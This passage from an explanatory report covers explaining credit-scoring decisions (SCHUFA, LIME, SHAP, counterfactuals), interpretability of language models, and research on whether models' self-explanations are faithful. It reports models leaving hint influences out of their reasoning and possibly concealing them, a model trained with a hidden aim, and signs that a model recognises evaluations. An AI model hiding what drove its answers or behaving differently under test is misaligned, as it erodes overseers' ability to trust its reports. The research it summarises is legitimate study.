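Banks have to run better tests. According to banking.vision's *The SCHUFA shadow database* (2026), an article on a consultancy's blog, a bank that uses the new score in an officially approved rating system must show that it separates good from bad risks among the bank's own customers, typically better than the old score did. The bank cannot rely on SCHUFA's general assurances, and regulators generally want at least five years of history. The results would answer the question about accuracy, but banks have no duty to publish them.

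Although a simpler model is easier to explain, proving that it is good enough takes just as much data. To work out what a person's new score would have been in 2021, SCHUFA needs that person's data from 2021, and it has kept some records beyond the normal deletion periods for this purpose. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse has been investigating this practice since spring 2025. If he prohibits it, banking.vision warns, banks would lack an obvious way to test future versions of the score.

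#### Who uses it and who objects

About a quarter of the companies that used the old industry scores had switched to the new score by March 2026, including eight of SCHUFA's 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to be using it by the end of the year. The old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before they can change, so slow adoption is not good evidence that the new score predicts badly.

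SCHUFA sells some large clients data beyond the twelve criteria, drawn from a pool of 40, and has offered a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, according to an investigation by two German news organisations summarised in Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026). SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) defends the need for specialised models, arguing that a bank should not assess a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 loan, but criticises SCHUFA for damaging trust in its promise of transparency. Demand for the extra data suggests that some lenders find it useful, but does not show that a mortgage score has to be hard to follow, since SCHUFA could publish a second points table.

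*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints from March to May 2026. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts received 695 points. A 22-year-old objected that the score treats a short financial history as a risk, and others had lost points for switching to a cheaper bank or moving house. The federation selected striking cases, so the examples do not show how common these problems are.

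Several of these people could name the criterion they found unfair or senseless, which they could hardly have done under the old system. Blasek raises the same problem with a preview of the score from 2025, in which opening three accounts or cards within 28 days left a person with 82 points, while doing so over three months left none. This is partly because SCHUFA counts several enquiries within 28 days as one. But customers can't tell from the points table why spreading enquiries out should lower the score so much, and they can't check an answer that simply appeals to SCHUFA's statistics.

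Other people told the consumer organisations that their scores had fallen at the changeover although their finances had not changed, and that SCHUFA had sent only general replies when they asked why. The new table alone cannot explain the fall, because that would require comparing it with the old score entry by entry, and SCHUFA never published the old weights. Birkholz once justified keeping the algorithm secret by citing the risk from competitors, according to Universität Hohenheim's *Bericht Vortrag Birkholz*.

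A simpler model can show that an operator did not need a complex one, but it explains only its own predictions. Two equally accurate models may reject different people, or reject the same person for different reasons. If a bank still uses an old SCHUFA score, an applicant it rejected can add up all twelve entries in the new table correctly and learn nothing certain about why. To find out why, an analyst has to examine the model the bank used.

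## Explanations that analysts extract from a model

Popular methods for explaining scoring models extend the analyst's approach to the loan applicant's case, changing one entry at a time and rerunning the model. They differ in which changes they make and how they summarise the results, so they can produce different explanations for the same refusal. Neural networks that read text are harder to explain this way, so researchers usually examine their internal workings.

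### Fitting a simple model around one decision

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), explains one prediction with a local surrogate. This is a simple model that imitates the complex one, but only for applications similar to the one in question. The analyst builds it in four steps:

1. Make several thousand random variations of the application.
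2. Run the bank's model on each of them.
3. Give more weight to the variations closest to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few inputs to the results.

In symbols, if f is the bank's model, g the surrogate and π(z) the weight of variation z, the analyst looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of inputs g uses. The weights in g are the explanation.

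Take the applicant whose estimated risk was 23 percent with two missed payments and 14 percent with none. Suppose the model gives 22 percent for one missed payment, because the first matters far more than the second. A straight line fitted to these three estimates with equal weight gives 15.2, 19.7 and 24.2 percent for zero, one and two missed payments. The line correctly shows that missed payments raise the risk. But its estimate for one missed payment is below the bank's cut-off of 20 percent, which implies that she would have got the loan, when the model would still have refused her.

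The analyst chooses how similar the applications must be. Considering only very similar ones reduces such errors, but the explanation then covers fewer cases. Because the variations are random, running LIME twice on the same application can also produce different weights.

Even a rough local explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 students with some training in machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after LIME had highlighted the parts of each photograph that drove the prediction. The number who suspected that the classifier was relying on snow rose from 12 to 25. However, the researchers had planted this flaw, and snow in a photograph is easier to spot than a comparable flaw in a table of credit data would be.

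### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, presented SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs so that the shares add up. SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint profit among partners. The analyst starts with the model's estimate for a person when none of the facts about them are known, reveals the facts one at a time, and notes how much each one changes the estimate. The order affects the result, so the analyst averages over all possible orders.

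A different applicant has a low income and several missed payments. The model predicts a default risk of 0.10 when given neither fact, 0.16 when given only the income, 0.30 when given only the missed payments, and 0.50 when given both.

| Order in which the analyst reveals the facts | Income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then missed payments | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Missed payments, then income | 0.20 | 0.20 |
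| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The two averages add up to 0.40, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.50. Taken separately, the facts add only 0.06 and 0.20, or 0.26 in total. The remaining 0.14 arises because this model adds more for a low income when the person has also missed payments. Shapley's formula splits that amount equally, giving 0.07 to each fact.

With n inputs, the share of input i is

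φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the estimate when the model has only the facts in S. Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies four conditions at once. The shares must add up to the total, inputs that always contribute equally must get equal shares, an input that never changes anything must get nothing, and the shares for two games added together must be the sum of the shares for each.

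These conditions leave open what it means for a fact to be unknown. A credit model usually needs a value for every input, so the analyst fills the gap with values from other people. If the values come from all past applicants, a low income may explain little of a refusal, because many of those applicants also had low incomes. If they come only from applicants the bank approved, the same income may become the main reason for the refusal. The inserted values can also create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history, and the model's estimates for them may be erratic.

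Calculation is another obstacle. Forty inputs have more than a trillion possible subsets, so analysts usually sample some of them. Faster exact methods exist for models made of decision trees.

Applicants can easily misread a share of 0.13 for income as meaning that a higher income would lower the risk by 0.13. In the example, hiding the income lowers the estimate by 0.20, and replacing it with a high income might lower it further. Someone who wants to know what would have changed the decision needs a different method.

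### Finding a change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell showed how to calculate one in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The analyst sets the desired result, here an estimate of no more than 20 percent, and looks for the smallest total change to the application that produces it.

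To compare dollars with missed payments, the analyst needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people, so a change of $8,000 counts for less where incomes differ widely. The analyst also rules out changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger, and runs the model on the altered application to confirm that the decision is different.

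For the applicant at 23 percent, removing the missed payments is one answer. If every extra $1,000 of income lowers her estimate by 0.4 percentage points, earning $8,000 more is another, because it brings her to 19.8 percent. Both are true. The first tells her which entry to dispute if it is wrong. The second is more useful for planning if she did miss the payments, since she cannot undo them. But if the bank sent only the second, she would not learn that her payment record had counted against her.

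A counterfactual is the easiest of the three kinds of explanation to check, because anyone with access to the model can run the altered application. But this confirms only the model's output for that application. If she earns the extra $8,000 by changing jobs, her length of employment drops to zero, which may raise the estimate again. The bank may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

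### When methods disagree

The example with two facts allows three defensible measures of how much income mattered. Income adds 0.06 on its own, hiding it while missed payments remain visible takes away 0.20, and its Shapley value is 0.13. Missed payments matter more than income on all three measures, but with dozens of inputs the measures can also rank the inputs differently.

Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues studied how often this happens in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They applied six methods, including LIME and versions of SHAP, to four datasets, one of which came from the COMPAS records. For each pair of methods, they counted how many of the most important inputs matched and checked whether the methods agreed on the order of those inputs and on whether each raised or lowered the prediction. The methods often disagreed, and 21 of the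 25 data scientists the team interviewed said they often ran into such disagreements at work. The data scientists had no agreed way to resolve them, and many relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

Counterfactual methods also disagree. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2023), Dieter Brughmans, Lissa Melis and David Martens found high levels of disagreement among more than 192,000 explanations, which they generated by using 12 such methods on 40 datasets. Some disagreement is to be expected, since a refusal can have many true counterfactuals, but an applicant receives only one or two, and the choice of method largely decides which. Whoever controls the method can therefore influence what it shows, and *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that explanations can be used to manipulate the people who receive them.

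Methods can disagree even when a decision has an explanation, because they measure different things. If LIME, SHAP and a simple re-run of the model all rank missed payments first, the bank can name them as the main reason with some confidence. If the methods disagree, the bank can investigate why. Often the cause will be two inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as total debt and monthly repayments. One method divides the importance between them, while another assigns it all to one. A notice that names both inputs would be more accurate than one that names only one of them.

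### Whether the methods satisfy the law

Under European law, an explanation should be both intelligible and true. In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya, Marco Huber and colleagues examined what several areas of law, including data protection and product liability, require of explanations. They found that the required properties differ by area and that current explanation methods fall short, especially in how correct their explanations are and how well they indicate their own uncertainty.

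*The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports a study in which legal scholars assessed technical explanations of automated decisions in a questionnaire and follow-up interviews. Some scholars were sceptical and others optimistic. The researchers could not say that any of the methods they presented complied with the GDPR, but they did not find that all of them were illegal. The scholars sometimes lacked technical knowledge about what an explanation could guarantee.

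*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) lists the properties that the AI Act's provisions on explanation seem to require, matches them with the properties of existing methods, and ranks the methods by their potential to comply. Because no general measurements of these properties exist, the ranking starts from qualitative judgements. It can help operators choose a method, but they still have to test whether the method explains their own model accurately.

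Stefan Haufe and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) that even an accurate explanation of a model may not reveal whether a decision was wrong. They show that popular methods assign importance to inputs that are statistically unrelated to the outcome the model is meant to predict.

A lender's data could easily contain an entry, such as payments in transit, that doesn't predict default by itself but improves a model's estimates. Suppose that only a person's real debt predicts default, but the credit bureau reports $10,000 because it has not yet processed a $2,000 payment. The best model subtracts the payment in transit from the reported debt to get the real debt of $8,000. An explanation method then correctly reports that payments in transit lowered the estimated risk of default. An applicant might conclude that people with payments in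 transit are safer borrowers, and an auditor might conclude that the model relies on an irrelevant entry and should drop it. Both would be mistaken, and removing the entry would make the model worse.

To find out whether a loan refusal was an error, an analyst needs evidence from outside the model, such as corrected records or the repayment history of similar borrowers. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals can show where to look for it.

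### Tracing an answer inside a language model

These methods work best when an analyst can vary named inputs one at a time, but an applicant's covering letter has no such inputs. To explain how a language model responds to the letter, researchers can study the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a particular text. Unlike the model's weights, these numbers change from one text to the next.

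Individual units inside the model, called neurons, are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) therefore studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku through a replacement model. The researchers trained this model to reproduce the effects of the original's neurons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a word, a place or a plan to rhyme. The researchers label each feature by reading examples of text that activate it.

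For a given prompt, analysts trace how the active features strengthen or weaken one another and the final answer. They record these influences as arrows in a diagram called an attribution graph. They then remove the minor features and group similar ones to form a hypothesis about how the model produced the answer. They test it on the original model by suppressing or adding features and checking whether the answer changes as they expect from the graph.

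"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model answers with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or it might have identified Texas first. The researchers' graph of the model's computation contained both a direct route from Dallas to Austin and a route through features for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step helped produce the answer, because a wrong account of the Texas features would probably have predicted the wrong result.

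#### How much the method explains

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal estimate for prompts they chose, so it is not the probability of explaining a randomly selected answer. Even where they succeeded, they found only a small part of the mechanism. They study a replacement model that does not match the original exactly, and they fill each gap with an error term they cannot interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them.

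"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" partly supports the complexity claim. It reports that the model's mechanisms can "apparently only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for fairly simple prompts. Nobody can currently give the applicant the full mechanism behind a language model's answer in a form she could follow. But the Dallas experiment did determine whether one intermediate step affected the answer, which is a narrower question.

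The work is also slow. Anthropic estimated that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours to analyze, while a credit file with a covering letter may run to thousands of words. These estimates date from 2025 and are for a small model released in 2024. The success rate could rise with better tools or fall with larger models.

Failing to find a computation in a model is weak evidence that it isn't there. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a computation relevant to safety. If an auditor searched the bank's model for signs of a racial stereotype and found none, the auditor still could not rule one out. Testing the model on pairs of letters that differ only in the applicant's name would be a useful second check.

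Access can be a greater obstacle than complexity. Tracing requires the model's weights and activations, which a bank that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for producing attribution graphs of popular open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An operator that runs one of these models therefore has a means of looking inside it, although it may lack the staff to do so.

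### Turning activations into English

Reading an attribution graph takes expertise, but in May 2026 Anthropic researchers published a method that produces explanations in ordinary sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short English description, and the second produces a reconstruction of the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

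They measure closeness by the fraction of variance explained, calculated like the R² in the Fragile Families Challenge, so a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Before this training, the two copies learn from summaries written by another Claude model, which brings their score to between 0.3 and 0.4. After it, they score between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have helped solve real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the model wrote any Russian, so the researchers looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found some.

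In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that figure, and an attribution graph supported this.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more demanding test. Researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to discover the aim without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3 percent without them, even when it had other tools for examining the model.

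#### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Many of the descriptions are false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared them with the text the model had been reading, they found invented quotations and names. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 version's claims about the general theme were plausible, but only 24 percent of its claims about specific details were. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several neighbouring words and check them by other means.

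Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the reconstruction test itself, because a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. Suppose a description has two parts: the activation occurs near words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the second, which a reader would take as the explanation, could be wrong without lowering the score much.

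The experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this argument. It used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and replaced the initial summaries with deliberately false ones. After training, the system explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for a normal version, even though 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that the descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. A version trained only on the part of the summary about the last word reached 67 percent.

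Training removed some kinds of error. When the experimenters added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial summary, it soon disappeared from the descriptions, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction. But training also made the normal version less truthful, with the share of plausible claims falling from 21 to 7.6 percent. These percentages probably do not apply to Opus 4.6, which is much larger and produces more accurate descriptions. The result still shows that a good reconstruction score does not guarantee a true description.

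Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran experiments that go beyond reconstruction. In one, the model had planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description of the model's activation to refer to a mouse, converted the old and new descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but say the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They propose that reports separate the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part about what the activation does, and mark the second part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it with this kind of intervention.

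Such tests are hardest to interpret when they look for the hidden reasoning that auditors most want to find. Anthropic reports that the descriptions contained signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, but in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Making test questions more realistic tended to reduce these signs. These results suggest that something inside the model distinguishes tests from normal use. But Šekrst and Geld object that the activation could represent artificial wording or the format of the questions rather than a belief about being tested. There is no independent record of the model's belief against which to check either interpretation.

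In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) combined activations from several layers and positions and reduced the number of false claims. Their tests included detecting whether a hint had misled a model and whether the model had silently made something up. All the results improved early in training, but longer training made some of them worse.

The method also takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of words for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for covering every word of a text much longer than about 10,000 words or word fragments. A bank could still use it to investigate a single disputed letter, but would need a second method to confirm the result before giving the applicant a reason.

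### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

The methods described so far look for concepts that people already have names for, such as missed payments or Texas. A very capable system might instead rely on ideas that no human has. An operator could then say that it knows what the system is doing but that nobody would understand it. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested a version of this claim with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

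In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that might represent useful ideas. They kept only the patterns that were teachable and new. A pattern was teachable if another AI system played better on relevant positions after learning from examples of it, and new if it contained information missing from records of human games.

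The researchers then turned the remaining patterns into chess puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters solved some puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four did better the second time, and *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports gains of 6 to 42 percentage points.

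Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary. With four players each solving a few dozen puzzles, a gain of 6 points could be due to chance. Practice may also have helped, and some of the later puzzles may have been easier. The result is still good evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman system has discovered. It does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, because the researchers selected patterns that another AI system had already learned.

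Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in another chess program, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. This suggests that the deeper layers may rely largely on unfamiliar ideas, either ones that people could learn but have not yet named or ones that people could not learn at all. This kind of test cannot distinguish the two, but a teaching experiment can at least show that people can learn some of the ideas.

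The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without a verbal account of each idea. They became better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but their scores do not show whether they could have explained those moves to someone else. A loan applicant would need the decision explained in words, and could not be expected to study dozens of sample applications to understand it.

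## What language models say about their own reasoning

If a bank's language model rejects an application, the bank can ask the model why. The model may name a reason or reply that its reasoning was too complex to explain. Either answer is informative only if it depends on how the model reached its decision.

People often give plausible but wrong reasons for what they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked. In other experiments, participants' reasons closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the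 situation. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer a likely cause of their behaviour, much as an outsider would, instead of observing the real one.

### Influences that models leave out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In one experiment, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several example questions whose correct answer was always option A, then asked a new one. In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models gave other reasons for the biased answers in their step-by-step explanations. Of the 426 explanations the team read, one mentioned the bias.

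Companies have since trained models to write long reasoning traces, which might have described the models' reasoning more accurately. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and examined the cases where the hint switched the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. A reader of such a long trace might well have called the reasoning complex, even though a single line in the question had decided the answer.

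In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 newer models with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2 percent for GPT-5.2 and 48.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures aren't comparable with Chen's, because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it. The count also relied on a keyword search.

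When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4 percent of the time. Mehta infers that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading the question. When told in advance to report any hints, the models did so 100 percent of the time, but they also reported hints in 68.2 percent of questions that contained none. A bank that ordered its model to list every influence on a decision might therefore get some invented ones.

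### Wrong accounts of simple reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a complete but false account of how it added 36 and 59. They traced the steps inside the model with an attribution graph. One pathway estimated that the result was near 92, another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which 6 plus 9 makes 15 and you carry the one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

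The school method shows why 95 is correct, but it isn't a faithful explanation, because the model used a different method. Saying that the computation was too complex to explain would also have been wrong, since the two pathways can be described in a few sentences. If models learn to explain themselves from human writing, they will probably also call their reasoning complex when people would, even if the computation was simple.

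Models can also describe their own faults eloquently without performing any better. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct ages and asked the model to explain its choices.

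DeepSeek V4 used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, and the passages Lee read were about its own reasoning. When the models received no background information, DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate, at 23 percent where guessing would give 33, and the most confident, at 88 percent. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate but used the word in only two of 114 explanations. Three texts are too few to measure how often models misjudge age, but they are enough to show that a model's frank admission of stereotyping does not indicate how it judges, particularly since these models already knew the right answers when they wrote their admissions.

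### Asking a model what would have changed its decision

A language model can also write a counterfactual explanation itself, and a researcher can check it by making the change it describes and asking the model again. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. In one task, the model predicted whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers collected each model's predictions for all 1,600 combinations of these inputs, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse any prediction.

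When asked for a change that would reverse its prediction, o3 always gave one that worked, but the change was usually far larger than necessary. When asked to change a house priced below the threshold into one above it, o3 gave the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms, 46 percent of the time. A rejected loan applicant could similarly learn from a bank's model that she would have got the loan with an income of a million dollars, which is true but useless to her.

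Asking for the smallest change led the models to change too little. In a task about predicting income, the share of suggested changes that worked fell from 97 to 36 percent on average. Across all the tasks, models found the smallest change only 14.9 percent of the time. Unstable predictions were not the main cause of the failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91.4 percent of its failed suggestions failed with every wording.

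A change that is too small is the worse mistake for the applicant, because she might spend a year raising her income by the $3,000 the model named and be refused again. The models in this study date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may do better, but a bank would have to run the altered application to find out.

### Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

A person can usually tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mind that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that without it, a language model's report about itself may be a guess from evidence that anybody could use. Researchers test for privileged access by checking whether a model explains or predicts itself better than another model does with the same evidence. Nisbett and Wilson made the same kind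 of comparison between people and outsiders.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave language models further training on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. In a typical task, the model saw a list of animals to continue and had to say what the second letter of its answer would be, without writing the answer out first. The researchers then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour and tested how well each predicted the first model on new tasks. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent when Llama predicted GPT-4o.

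Binder and colleagues suggest that the advantage may arise because the model works out its answer internally and reads off the second letter, which would let it predict its answer but not explain it. This would also explain why models could not predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. In a test closer to oversight, Llama and GPT-4o each predicted whether Llama would change its answer if a user questioned it. Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behavior.

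Other apparent successes also need no inside knowledge. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model that has just written a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the real setting. It is presumably judging by the sentence. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in the experiments it examines, a simple statistical model given only the input does as well as the language model's own reports.

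Some of the reports models give about themselves depend on what is happening inside them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher added the activation pattern for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, while the model was processing an unrelated question. When asked whether it noticed anything unusual, the model named the concept in some trials. The paper describes the evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own internal states as mixed overall.

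### Reporting weights that training instilled

A bank cares more about whether a model reports its reasons correctly than about how it knows them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this by giving them preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose repeatedly between two options. One, called Macbeth, chose between condos that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random weight from −100 to 100, so Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings. Each character picked the option with the higher weighted sum.

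The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of these choices without showing them the weights. It then had the models make new choices and used those choices to calculate how much weight they gave each feature. In separate conversations, it asked them how much weight they would give each feature. The reported and calculated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29 percent (0.54 squared) of the variation in the calculated weights.

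Common sense cannot explain this result, because the same models' reports had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 without the fine-tuning. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for preferences that the researchers had not instilled. The best result in the human studies they cite is about 0.80.

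Lenders make decisions like these using named inputs, and the models could say roughly which inputs had counted. So it would have been false for them to claim that their reasoning was too complex to explain, even though the preferences were spread across a very large network. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, since training on the choices may also have taught them to describe those choices. But a weighted sum of five features is about as simple as a decision gets, so the experiment provides little evidence about decisions based on, for example, a covering letter.

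### Training models to describe their computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the results of experiments on their own workings. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered a question containing a hint, then predicted whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. It got both parts right 8.9 percent of the time before training and 83.4 percent after. A Llama model trained on the same facts about Qwen got both right 58.1 percent of the time.

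Before extra training, a statement from Qwen that it could not tell what had influenced its answer would have been close to the truth. The training removed most of that inability. A model's claim that it lacks access to its reasoning may therefore reflect how its developer trained it, rather than a limit on what it could report.

The advantage of self-explanation seems to come partly from the similarity between the explainer and the model being explained. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe what patterns of activations in Llama-3.1-8B represented, an earlier Llama of the same size did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. Qwen and a Llama almost nine times larger did worse. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument that would explain this result, which is that models are best at predicting the models most like them, and every model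 is most like itself. An auditor may therefore learn as much from a closely related model as from the bank's own.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that developers can also train a model to behave the way it says it does. If a model says that it ignores applicants' postcodes, the developer could make that explanation true by training the model to ignore them.

### How much ordinary explanations help

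Most users will ask ordinary questions of models that have had no special training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured whether the explanations these models give help others predict what the models will do. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two entries. Five other models predicted each tested model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, once with its explanation and once without.

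The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 80 percent with it, the explanation removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 33 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 36.5 percent, so their explanations improved predictions but left most of the errors.

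The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of a self-explanation's value therefore came from explaining the answer sensibly, which a different model could also have done.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, which showed that the simple principle it had stated was false.

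In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behaviour in responses to real users' requests. They edited the requests, ran the models again, and recorded which edits made a difference. Training models on these results made them much better at predicting the effect of new edits. But when Qwen3-8B and a Llama model were each trained on results from both models, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

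| Study | Task | Model about itself | Other model about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Predict features of Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Predict whether Llama 70B changes its answer when questioned | 74.5% | 76.5% |
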